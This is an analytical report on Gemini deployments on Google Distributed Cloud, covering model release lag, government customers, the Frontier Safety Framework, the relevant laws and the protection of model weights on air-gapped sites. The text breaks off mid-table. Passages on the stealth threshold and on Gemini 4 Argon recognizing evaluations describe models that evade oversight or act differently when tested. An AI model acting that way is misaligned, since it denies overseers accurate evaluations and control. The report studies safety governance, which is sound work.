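Customers on GDC get new models later than customers of Google's cloud. The gap is easiest to calculate for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is faster and cheaper than Google's largest models. It became generally available in Google's cloud on 19 May 2026, and Lagonsin reported its general availability on air-gapped GDC on 30 October, five months and 11 days later. The actual lag could be shorter, by days at most, if Google announced the release before the article appeared.

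| Model | In Google's cloud | On air-gapped GDC | On connected GDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | Named at the launch on 27 August 2025 | Preview since 3 September 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Named at the launch on 27 August 2025 | Not in the documentation of June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Reported on 30 October 2026, 5.4 months later | Not in the documentation of June 2026 |
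| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Introduced 21 July 2026 | Not in the October announcement, so more than three months behind | Came out after that documentation |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Not in the October announcement | Came out after that documentation |

The 5.4 months understate how far behind an air-gapped customer was. When 3.5 Flash arrived in October, its successor had already been out for more than three months (Doshi, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*). In the same month, Google brought the much newer Gemini 4 Argon to its cloud (Morange, *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*). By 23 November it was also offering a version of Gemini 4 Neon for cybersecurity work (Google Cloud, 2026, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*). The customer also needs time to bring a new model into the data center and test it.

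It is harder to tell which models connected customers have. In June 2026 Google Cloud's documentation listed only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been in preview there for nine months. But in April Sambi had announced that the "latest Gemini Flash models" were available in preview to connected customers on Blackwell servers, and Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026) noted that Google was bringing Gemini 3 to both versions of GDC. The documentation may have been out of date, or the newer models may have been open only to selected customers. A connected customer in June was therefore either close to the current models or at least nine months behind.

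The documentation for the air-gapped version is even less helpful. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* listed only embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare passages by meaning. It listed no version of Gemini, although Google had announced Gemini's general availability on the platform ten months earlier. A model's absence from these pages is therefore weak evidence that customers can't get it.

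Some on-premises versions also accept less text at once. In April 2025 Shirodkar promoted Gemini's ability to analyze a million tokens. Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* for the air-gapped platform listed a limit of 32,000 tokens in July 2026, roughly 24,000 English words. The connected model's name, "Gemini 2.5 Flash 128k", suggests a limit of 128,000. Google may have raised the air-gapped limit when it added 3.5 Flash, but in July an analyst could not have given the model a long investigation file all at once.

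Google's enterprise search, which entered preview on air-gapped GDC in October, partly gets around such limits. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first indexes the customer's text, audio and video, then finds the passages that seem relevant to a question and gives only those to Gemini. The model can miss something important if the search doesn't find it.

### The Cirrascale offer

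Cirrascale, a US company that rents out computing for AI, announced on 23 April 2026 that Gemini on GDC was "now available" on its platform, according to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). The company offers connected and fully air-gapped versions to buyers including defense and other public bodies. It calls this "on-premises", but the machines are in Cirrascale's data centers rather than the customer's.

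There is no public confirmation that Cirrascale's offer has reached general availability, although it is described as "now available." The single-server version that Google documents was still in public preview in June. Cirrascale also doesn't specify in its description whether customers get one server or a larger system.

Cirrascale promises "no capability compromise" compared with Gemini in Google's cloud and mentions long context windows, which let a model take in more text at once. That promise is doubtful, at least for customers who chose an air-gapped system before the October update, because Google's air-gapped documentation lists a 32,000-token limit.

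### Customers outside the United States

Google named three Singaporean government bodies among the first users of Gemini on GDC. The Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT) belongs to the defense ministry, GovTech builds digital services for the whole government, and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX) develops technology for the police and other security services.

| Organization | What is public | Gemini or only GDC? |
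|---|---|---|
| CSIT, Singapore | On Google's list of early adopters | Gemini, on Google's word |
| GovTech, Singapore | On Google's list of early adopters | Gemini, on Google's word |
| HTX, Singapore | On the list; its chief AI officer described plans for Gemini | Gemini, though not clearly in use at the time |
| KDDI, a Japanese telecom company | On Google's list of early adopters | Gemini, on Google's word |
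| Liquid C2, a technology company | On Google's list of early adopters | Gemini, on Google's word |
| Samsung SDS, a South Korean technology company | Its chief executive described results from using it | Gemini, in use |
| Airtel's defense and government customers, India | Airtel names no customer | GDC; Gemini not confirmed |

The evidence is best for HTX. In April 2025 its chief AI officer, Ang Chee Wee, spoke about GDC, the Vertex AI platform and a search tool, but did not mention Gemini. In August he said that the ability to deploy Gemini on GDC "will allow" the agency to connect its on-premises data with the latest AI. HTX clearly intended to use Gemini, but he did not say that it had started. The only evidence for CSIT and GovTech is their place on Google's list, which doesn't show what they paid for or how many people use it.

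Samsung SDS is the only customer in the table that has described results. Its chief executive, Junhee Lee, credited Gemini on GDC with improving the company's manufacturing, for example by predicting when machines would need maintenance. He gave no figures, and the quotation appeared in Google's announcement.

In July 2026, Google said that companies and public bodies would be able to run Gemini in Indian data centers through GDC, with supporting services that need no connection to the public internet, according to The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026). Google has not announced a buyer in India. A defense ministry's purchase of air-gapped GDC is not evidence that it uses Gemini, because it may want GDC mainly for storage, databases or translation.

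### What the Secret and Top Secret authorizations cover

Google's claims about classified work in the United States are similarly ambiguous. Shirodkar described air-gapped GDC as "authorized for US Government Secret and Top Secret missions" and added in the same sentence that Gemini is available on it. The authorization he mentioned was for the platform, and he did not say who granted it or which services it included, so his statement does not establish that the government cleared Gemini for Top Secret use.

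The Pentagon's authorization for Secret information covers Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash. But Google Cloud last reviewed its public list of covered services a month before it released Gemini 3.5 Flash and six months before that model reached air-gapped sites, so the list doesn't show whether the Pentagon accepts a new version of Flash automatically or wants to examine it first. For Top Secret work, Google has published no list that includes Gemini.

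Google has been more careful about this distinction in Europe. It told partners of Google Cloud Dedicated that future deployments in strictly regulated countries such as France would need separate approval, and not to promise customers that the platform's existing approvals would carry over.

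## What the Frontier Safety Framework requires before a model goes to a government

Google decides for itself whether a Gemini model is too dangerous to release, and it uses the Frontier Safety Framework to judge severe risks. Government approvals such as Impact Level 6 concern the security of a platform and the data on it. The framework has no separate rules for government customers, so a defense ministry's copy of Gemini goes through the same steps as a release to companies or the public. Google can, however, treat small, private releases more lightly.

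Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026, after version 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025 and 3.0 in September 2025. Version 3.1 appears to be the latest. Google DeepMind still listed it as the newest in late July, and *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) covered its changes as news on 23 September. In October, Google assessed a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, against thresholds with the same names as those in version 3.1.

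### The thresholds

Most of the thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. "Uplift" means how much the model helps people beyond what they could do without generative AI. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

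| Threshold | Risk type | A model reaches it when |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift TCL | Misuse | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a CBRN attack with significant harm |
| CBRN uplift level 1 CCL | Misuse | It gives the same people enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyber uplift level 1 CCL | Misuse | It helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
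| Harmful manipulation level 1 CCL (exploratory) | Misuse | It can systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Misalignment | It understands its own situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control |
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 CCL | Machine learning research | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
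| ML R&D automation level 1 CCL | Machine learning research | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

The last two thresholds depend on what a model does for AI research, so they have little to do with how a ministry would use it. The others matter more for a government release, and some of them are vague. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, pointed out that Google never explains how "significant" CBRN harm differs from "severe" harm in practice. The staff member also found the stealth threshold too loosely defined and wanted to know which tests would show that a model had reached it.

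The stealth threshold in version 3.1 has more force than its predecessor in version 3.0. Google DeepMind called the earlier misalignment levels exploratory, and no decision to accept a risk depended on them. A model that reaches the new threshold needs periodic assessments of the risk that it will act against its users' or developers' wishes.

### The five steps in a government release

Google starts with risk identification, working out how a model could cause serious harm. For cyber risk, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware and espionage by states. Experts estimated what each stage of an attack had cost and how much of that stage AI could take over. Google could write a similar scenario for a model connected to a military network, but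 the framework doesn't require one for each customer.

The next step is the inherent risk assessment, an estimate of how dangerous the model would be with no mitigations. Google must do this before it first releases a new frontier model to anyone outside the company. It runs "early warning evaluations", which test for the dangerous skills in the table. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below the CCLs to get some warning before a model reaches a CCL. Customers with Gemini in their own data centers have so far received models that Google had already released in its cloud, so Google should have finished these tests long before those customers received the models.

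The third step is mitigation. Google can choose the specific security and deployment measures once a model reaches a threshold.

Google then estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains with those measures in place. Under the framework, Google may consider how well the safeguards work, how likely someone is to get around them or switch them off, and how widely it plans to release the model. It may also consider past misuse and what people could already do with other companies' public models. A model at a CCL also needs a safety case, a reviewable argument that Google has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.

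The model's location in the customer's building should matter most at this point. An estimate that assumes Google will notice and suspend a suspicious account is wrong for an air-gapped site.

The last step is risk acceptance. If a model has reached no threshold, Google accepts the risk without further justification. If it has reached a misuse threshold, Google must find that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable and that the weights are secure enough. Google recommends a security level for each critical capability level (CCL) but can accept a lower one, for example if Google's protection matches what other companies apply to similar models.

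The comparison with other companies' models could help Google justify releasing Argon. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench v1, a test of repairing security flaws, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7. Google could argue that an agency with access to those models gains little from Argon. The scores would be weak evidence about the models' ability to carry out attacks, though, because the test measures repairs. The framework also takes into account how good the other models' safeguards are, so equal skill alone wouldn't be enough to justify a release.

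It is unclear whether Google must repeat the last two steps for each way of delivering a model. Under the framework, an external deployment may go ahead only after a "governance function" accepts the residual risk, and the test concerns harm from "the proposed external deployment". Read literally, this requires a separate decision before Gemini goes to an air-gapped site, because the safeguards there differ from those in Google's cloud. Google could argue instead that one assessment covers a model wherever customers run it, and its published reports are organized by model. The literal reading seems better to me, since Google must consider the scope of the deployment.

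### What Google found in its models

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models on air-gapped GDC, reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro also reached that threshold but none of the CCLs. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set of cybersecurity tests, but didn't solve from start to finish any of the 13 in a newer set. In the CBRN tests, experts tried to extract help that an attacker couldn't easily find online. The model mostly saved them time, and its answers usually lacked the detail that a less experienced attacker would need.

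Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) described the model in February as the company's most advanced for complex tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro too reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

Results from different years are hard to compare because Google has changed how it measures risk. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, crossed the CBRN alert threshold, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on a laboratory biology benchmark but fell below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind explained that version 3.0 of the framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. That aim is sensible, since a model can answer exam questions about biology without being much help to an attacker, but it also means that a model can look safer than its predecessor partly because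 Google revised the test.

Argon's results are more worrying. Google's executive summary, quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes "a significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models in the areas the framework covers. Google could not rule out that Argon, without mitigations, was "approaching" three thresholds: the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological risks, and the stealth TCL. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of machine learning research as a whole, although Argon was automating parts of it.

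The word "approaching" is ambiguous. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google had promised that if it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a CCL, it would label the model accordingly and mitigate the risk. A model that is only approaching a CCL may not have reached it, and the framework requires a safety case only for models that have. Google took the results seriously enough to add mitigations for Argon, but the summary doesn't make clear which duties it thought applied.

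Zvi noted that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognize that it is being evaluated, and found mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, Google may underestimate what it would do on a ministry's network.

Under the framework, if a model has reached no threshold, Google can send it to an air-gapped site without showing that any safeguard works there. Google based its decision to release Gemini 3 Pro on the finding that the model wasn't capable enough to add much to a severe risk. Google couldn't rely on that argument as easily if it offered Argon to air-gapped customers.

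### When a release counts as "low-risk"

The glossary defines an external deployment as any release to an entity outside Google. That includes GenAI.mil and an air-gapped server in a ministry. Google calls an external deployment low-risk if it is small, private and restricted to particular groups or organizations.

Google may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release if the governance function finds that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. If that threshold is a CCL, Google also needs a safety case. These requirements are demanding if Google takes them seriously, and awkward because a convincing safety case normally depends on knowing what the model can do.

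GenAI.mil is private, since only the Pentagon's staff and contractors can use it, but with well over a million users it isn't "small scale" in any reasonable sense. If Google released a new frontier model there first, it would have to run the full assessment.

An air-gapped site with 200 analysts fits the definition much better. It is small and private, and one organization controls who gets in. The analysts may also hold security clearances, which would give Google some reason to trust them. But the framework's example of a low-risk release is one "to a small number of trusted testers". Testers try out a model and report problems, while the analysts would use it for real work and might report nothing to Google.

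The number of users is also a poor guide to the danger. One cyber specialist with a very capable model can attack many networks, using agents to work on several at once. If someone stole the weights, the danger would be the same even if only 200 people had been allowed to use them. Google can still consider these points when it judges the residual risk, but "small" and "private" count in favor of the release. The glossary also doesn't require Google to be able to see what happens in the deployment.

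The exemption would matter most when a government gets a model before the public does. This has already happened under the Fairwind Program, which Flynn (2026) announced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The program gives governments and other trusted partners limited access to Google's cyber defense tools. Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence* reports more than 650 partners, including government agencies and national cyber authorities. Partners may give the tools only to their internal security teams and must use protections such as multi-factor authentication.

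Google withheld Argon from the public when it introduced the model on 30 September, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Fairwind members got it first, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, and Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Hindustan Times quoted a Google executive as saying that trusted defenders would receive Argon "without cyber guardrails" so they could use all its defensive capabilities.

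Google therefore planned to remove a safeguard for selected customers from a model that might be close to the cyber CCL. The framework allows this if vetting users and limiting access keep the residual risk acceptable. Defenders need to find flaws before attackers exploit them, and a model that refuses to discuss attacks is less useful for that. Whether a release to 650 organizations is still small is debatable. Google may not have needed the exemption, because in October it published a long assessment of Argon that includes a section on Fairwind.

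### If the safeguards change after release

Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google repeats the capability assessment for a later version of a model only if two conditions are met. The new version must have meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance, and Google must believe that this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, written under version 3.0, Google gave only the first condition, so version 3.1 seems to give Google more discretion to skip a test.

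Neither loosening a safety filter nor moving the model to a building where Google can't monitor it meets these conditions. Google measures a model's capabilities as if it had no mitigations, so loosening the filter wouldn't change the result. This makes some sense, because neither change adds to the model's capabilities. But both change the residual risk, and the framework is weaker on when Google must revisit that.

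The rules for residual risk provide the best argument that such a change does require a review. Google is supposed to estimate how likely someone is to deactivate its safeguards, and to detect "substantial changes that invalidate our risk assessment". If a government asks Google to loosen a filter, Google knows about the change without monitoring anyone. It also knows before signing a contract that an air-gapped site will have no remote monitoring. A careful reviewer would take both facts into account, and any material update to a safety case has to go back to the governance function.

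But the framework doesn't list either event as a trigger. Google writes only that it "may" update its assessments as a result of monitoring after release, including information about incidents. At an air-gapped site, that information reaches Google only if the customer or an operator passes it on. If staff on site changed the filter settings, Google might not find out. And if the model had reached no threshold, there would be no residual risk assessment to update.

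Customers can also change what a model can do. An agency might tune Gemini on its own records of software flaws or connect it to hacking tools. Google promises to test models with the tools and extra computing power that people are likely to use, which partly addresses this. It also checks for gains in capability after its own training runs. The framework doesn't specify whether a customer's tuning counts as a new version, and Google couldn't easily test a version that existed only on an air-gapped server.

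In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google described reassessing a model until it retired the model or deployed a more capable one. A customer on GDC may still be running the old model months after the reassessments end.

### Whether a lawful customer can be a "threat actor"

Google defines misuse risk as the risk of "threat actors" using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm, but it doesn't define "threat actor." The Frontier Safety Framework may not apply to an air force that lawfully uses Gemini to choose targets, or to a police force that lawfully uses it to track people.

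The framework's wording suggests that Google did not have its customers in mind when it wrote about "threat actors", a term security specialists usually use for criminals, spies and others who attack a system or use it maliciously. The CBRN thresholds concern people with low to medium resources, a group unlikely to include a defense ministry. The framework does mention states, but as well-resourced outsiders who might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks.

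There is also a case for the broader reading, under which a state's use of the model determines whether it is a threat actor. The framework doesn't exempt governments, and the cyber CCL sets no limit on the attacker's resources. A military unit that used Gemini to shut down another country's power grid would cause severe harm whether or not its lawyers had approved the attack. Google also sells to several governments, and an operation that is lawful in one country may be a crime in the country it targets.

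Even on the broader reading, the framework wouldn't cover most targeting or surveillance. Both can do great harm, but neither is a CBRN threat, a cyberattack or a form of manipulation. The framework would cover them only where they overlap with those areas, for example if a government used Gemini to break into phones and watch their owners, or to deceive voters abroad. Google leaves other risks to its wider safety practices and its AI Principles, and says it may add new areas to the framework later.

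I think the narrow reading is closer to what Google meant, with offensive cyber operations as the hardest case. On that reading, a government customer can use Gemini in ways that many people would consider dangerous without Google breaking the framework. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, flagged the industry's turn to military use as an emerging source of harm.

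The rules on misalignment don't have this limit. If a model evades oversight on a military network, the framework covers that risk whoever the customer is and whether or not the mission is lawful.

### Who makes the decision

The "appropriate governance function" decides many of these questions. It accepts the residual risk and can allow Google to skip the capability tests, but Google doesn't identify it. Google DeepMind's single paragraph on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, and procedures for escalating decisions to more senior people.

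The GovAI staff member called this section thin. It doesn't specify who is responsible for which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The framework also allows Google to bring in outside experts but doesn't commit it to doing so at any particular point. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The staff member still considered version 3.1 an improvement overall, mainly because of the TCLs and the stronger security standard.

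These gaps matter more when the customer is a government. A large contract gives sales staff a reason to push for approval, and secrecy may limit how many reviewers can know the customer's plans. Google aims to tell "appropriate government authorities" if a model that has reached a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. In a defense deal, the government it warns may also be the customer.

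According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian report that cites Quartz, Google decided to move 90 people who assess its models' risks, including CBRN risks, from DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and government relations. Some of the staff worried about their independence and their access to the people who build the models. Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, said its work, size and access to DeepMind would not change. Google has not said whether the team belongs to the governance function, but the team produces evidence on which that function's decision would depend.

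Google publishes more evidence than it used to. Its report on Argon is 217 pages long and covers independent tests. Zvi welcomed the length but often couldn't tell what the scores meant. He also observed that AI companies increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgment, which works only if the people in charge care about safety.

### The laws behind the framework

The framework began as a voluntary promise, but two laws now give it some legal force. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to meet their duties under these laws, while Google appears to use the framework itself, as *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* noted with approval. Google may therefore also be breaking the law if it ignores its framework.

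California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and forbids them to make materially false statements about whether they are following it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for Google. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains any material change.

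SB 53 is weaker for work with the US government because it does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal entity and the developer. If a Pentagon contract obliged Google to loosen a filter on request, Google could probably obey both the contract and SB 53 by reviewing the risk first. If the review found the risk unacceptable and the contract still gave Google no right to refuse, the two would conflict, and the contract would prevail on that point. Google's other duties under SB 53 would remain.

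This exception covers only federal contracts, so a contract with Singapore or a US state would not qualify. It is harder to apply when agencies order Gemini for Government through the reseller Carahsoft, because that contract is between the government and Carahsoft. Google could cite its own agreement with the General Services Administration, but a court might require an actual conflict with the terms of that agreement.

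SB 53 also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, which is close to the narrow reading of "threat actor". If the military used Gemini in a lawful operation that killed many people, California would probably not treat the deaths as a risk that Google's framework had to address. The exclusion shouldn't apply if a foreign intelligence service stole the model from a military site.

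The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Google has signed the accompanying code of practice, under which it must write and follow a safety framework. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

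The Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. An air-gapped installation that served only a European defense ministry would be excluded. Google would probably still have duties for the Gemini model itself, including assessing its general risks, because it also sells the model to ordinary customers in Europe. But the Act wouldn't give the Commission a say over how the ministry used the model.

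The Act does cover ordinary police work and has specific rules for law enforcement. If a European interior ministry used the same installation for both counterintelligence and routine policing, the system would no longer serve national security exclusively, and the Act would apply to the policing.

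## Protecting model weights in a building Google does not control

When Google installs Gemini in a ministry's data center, it leaves a copy of the weights in a building that someone else guards. In the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind says weights need protection because anyone who obtains them may be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. A thief can also avoid filters and account checks by running the model on machines without them.

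Google can suspend a customer's account or fix a filter that people have learned to evade, but it can't recall stolen weights, and the thief can pass copies on. Stealing a model that couldn't help much with a cyberattack would mostly hurt Google's business, but stealing one that had reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) would give the thief the dangerous capability without the safeguards.

### How confidential computing works

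Ordinary encryption protects files stored on a disk or moving across a network, but not a running model. The processor needs the decrypted weights to compute an answer, and an administrator of an ordinary server can read what is in its memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to shield part of the memory from the machine's operator.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three parties who have reason to distrust each other. The model's owner worries that the server's operator will copy the weights. The data's owner worries that the other two will read or leak the data, and the operator worries that the software it is given to run is malicious. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* uses similar roles and counts an on-premises computing service as one kind of operator. A ministry that runs Gemini in its own data center may be both the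 data's owner and the operator, in which case Google needs to protect the weights from the customer.

NVIDIA's design works roughly like this:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and delivers the file to the customer's server.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a separate part of the computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The server's main operating system and its administrators can't read that memory.
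3. The GPU checks its own firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. According to Red Hat (2026), this happens before the operating system can communicate with the GPU, and it shows whether the device's owner has tampered with the firmware.
4. Software in the virtual machine collects reports from the processor and the GPU. These contain measurements, which are short codes computed from the software and firmware in use.
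5. An attestation service compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
6. If they match, a key service sends the decryption key into the virtual machine.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and starts answering prompts.

The GPU's protection depends on the processor's. Intel explains that the protected part of the processor establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data that passes between the two, so a serious flaw in the processor could expose the weights even if the GPU worked perfectly. NVIDIA tested the protection on Blackwell chips with the Qwen 3.5 model and reported only minimal slowdowns, so operators have little reason to switch it off for speed.

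Google uses at least part of this approach on the connected server, where attestation relies on Intel's SGX technology, according to Google Cloud. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that GDC more generally supports confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs, and NVIDIA said its technology would secure "sensitive code in the Gemini models" from unauthorized access. Google has not published an equivalent list of steps for the air-gapped racks, so NVIDIA's general design is only a guide to what may happen there.

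### What happens when the power goes off

The protected memory loses its contents when the machine loses power. Dave Driggers, the chief executive of Cirrascale, which offers Gemini on GDC to its own customers, said the model exists only in this kind of memory, so cutting the power erases it. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), he also said that if someone tampers with the machine, it shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

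If this works as Driggers described, the machine would react by itself and protect the weights without a connection to Google. But he sells the product, and Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) attributes the same claim to his company. Neither outlet reports an independent test.

His account also doesn't explain how an air-gapped server with nothing on its drives would get the weights back after a power cut, since it can't download a new copy. Google Cloud's specification for the connected server reserves six large drives for the confidential virtual machines' data. An encrypted copy of the weights probably stays on a drive, and only the decrypted copy disappears. That would be nearly as safe as storing nothing, as long as a thief couldn't also get the key.

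### Who holds the key

NVIDIA states that in its reference design, the company that made the model controls both the encrypted model and the keys, and that its system releases them only after successful attestation. NVIDIA offers the design to any company that wants to put a proprietary model in a customer's building.

Google could follow it fairly easily on a connected server, where a key service in Google's cloud could send the key over the internet. Google Cloud doesn't specify in its documentation who holds the key to the weights, but Google is the most likely holder, since it manages the software and receives the attestation signal.

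An air-gapped rack can't reach a key service in Google's cloud, and Google has not publicly explained who holds the key for such a rack or how it gets into the building. A sealed device on site could release the key after a local check, but the means of unlocking the weights would then stay in the customer's building. The platform already uses Thales devices to store encryption keys, though Google doesn't say that they hold the one for Gemini. A Google employee could also bring the key in and supply it when the rack starts, but the rack then couldn't restart after a power cut until that person returned.

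### Who checks the hardware without a connection

The attestation service in step 5 also normally runs somewhere else. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* compares three ways of checking its GPUs:

| Option | Where the check happens | Need for a network | NVIDIA's security rating | Suggested uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | NVIDIA's cloud | High | Highest | Production applications |
| Local | The customer's machine | Medium | High | Development, testing and air-gapped systems |
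| Trust Outpost | A service the customer runs on its premises | Low | High | Strict data sovereignty and air-gapped systems |

NVIDIA advertises the local option as having no network dependencies after setup. This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, which describes local software that still uses two of the company's cloud services. One provides the approved measurements, and the other reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a chip's certificate. Intel describes the same dependency for its own local verifier. A site that never connects would need stored copies of this information. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, Trust Outpost keeps these copies on the premises.

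Stored copies are less secure in two ways. First, an air-gapped site loses what NVIDIA lists as an advantage of hosting the approved values itself, which is that they stay outside the customer's possibly compromised systems. NVIDIA does sign the values, so a customer can't simply invent its own. Second, the copies go out of date. If NVIDIA revoked a certificate because someone had defeated a chip's protection, the site would keep trusting that chip until an employee carried in an update, perhaps weeks or months later.

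Who runs the attestation service matters even more. A bank can use customer-managed attestation to make sure that hackers haven't altered its servers, because the bank wants an accurate result. Google would also want to know whether the customer had altered the machine, and a result from a service the customer controls is poor evidence of that. The customer can choose Google to operate an air-gapped site, so Google could have its own cleared employees run the attestation and key services. If a local partner runs them, Google has to trust the partner, which may depend on the same government for much of its business.

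VentureBeat described Cirrascale's offer as a single server that a customer can run fully disconnected, in its own facility or in Cirrascale's. Google's connected server shuts down without a connection, so the disconnected one must use some other form of attestation, which Cirrascale and Google don't explain in their public descriptions.

Driggers explained how a disconnected server gets a new model. The server can connect briefly to Google over a private line, or Cirrascale can unplug and erase it and bring another one with the new version. Exchanging the servers would also remove the old weights from the building, but a ministry might object to letting a machine that has processed its secrets leave.

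### What the hardware makers exclude

NVIDIA lists several risks that its confidential computing design does not cover. Attestation shows that a server is running the approved program, but a flaw in the software that serves Gemini could still leak data from a machine that passes every check. Applications must also secure their own network connections and storage. An operator can always stop the workload, though this doesn't expose the weights.

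Neither that list nor NVIDIA's list of what the design protects against includes physical attacks. NVIDIA describes protections against things an administrator might do through software, such as inspecting memory or searching a disk. But a customer can keep a server for years and give specialists direct access to its parts. NVIDIA's description doesn't support VentureBeat's claim that even someone with physical possession of the hardware couldn't get at the model.

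### Google's security levels and RAND's attackers

Google uses a scale from RAND, a US research organization, to describe how well it protects model weights. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. A system at a given security level should probably stop attackers of the class with the same number. Google added level 2+ to the scale in version 3.1 of the framework.

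| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Where Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: amateurs | Nowhere |
| 2 | OC2: skilled individuals looking for easy targets | Only as the basis for 2+ |
| 2+ | OC2, with added measures against insiders and well-resourced groups that are not states | The CCLs for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| 3 | OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | The CCL for accelerating machine learning research |
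| 4 | OC4: routine operations by leading state hackers | The CCL for automating machine learning research |
| 5 | OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states | Nowhere |

Google adopted RAND's goals for each security level but not its detailed list of measures. A claim that Google has reached level 3 would therefore mean that its security is broadly as strong as RAND intended, even if Google had not taken every measure on the list. The framework's lower thresholds, the Tracked Capability Levels, have no recommended security level.

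Google justifies choosing 2+ for CBRN weapons by arguing that the people who would gain most from a model have modest resources and are unlikely to be able to carry out an OC3-level theft. This argument is reasonable if the thief and the weapon maker are the same people, but weaker if a more capable group steals the model and then sells or publishes it.

Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks. It still recommends level 2+ security for such a model, because automated defenses and changes in how society protects itself could limit the damage, while stronger security would slow innovation. Google adds that its actual security may often exceed the recommendation. But level 2+ is not expected to stop a state, and a state may own the building where GDC runs.

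For research models, level 3 may add measures that prevent anyone from getting access alone, and level 4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger data center security. A classified air-gapped site may have some level 4 features, such as isolation from other networks, without having everything in level 2+.

### A model at the cyber threshold on an air-gapped rack

Suppose Google sells a model at the cyber CCL to a foreign defense ministry, which puts it on an air-gapped rack that a local partner operates. Gemini 4 Argon may be close to that CCL. The framework would recommend level 2+ and gives six examples of measures that level may include. The table shows who could carry out each measure, first against outsiders and dishonest employees and then against the ministry itself.

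| Measure | Against outsiders and dishonest employees | If the ministry wants the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated insider risk team | The ministry; Google for its own staff | Nobody on site |
| Background checks and identity verification | The ministry and the partner; Google for its own staff | Nobody in a useful way |
| Review of training data | Google, before delivery | Google, before delivery |
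| Sandboxing of untrusted inputs | Google in its software; the ministry in its own applications | Google, only in the software it supplies |
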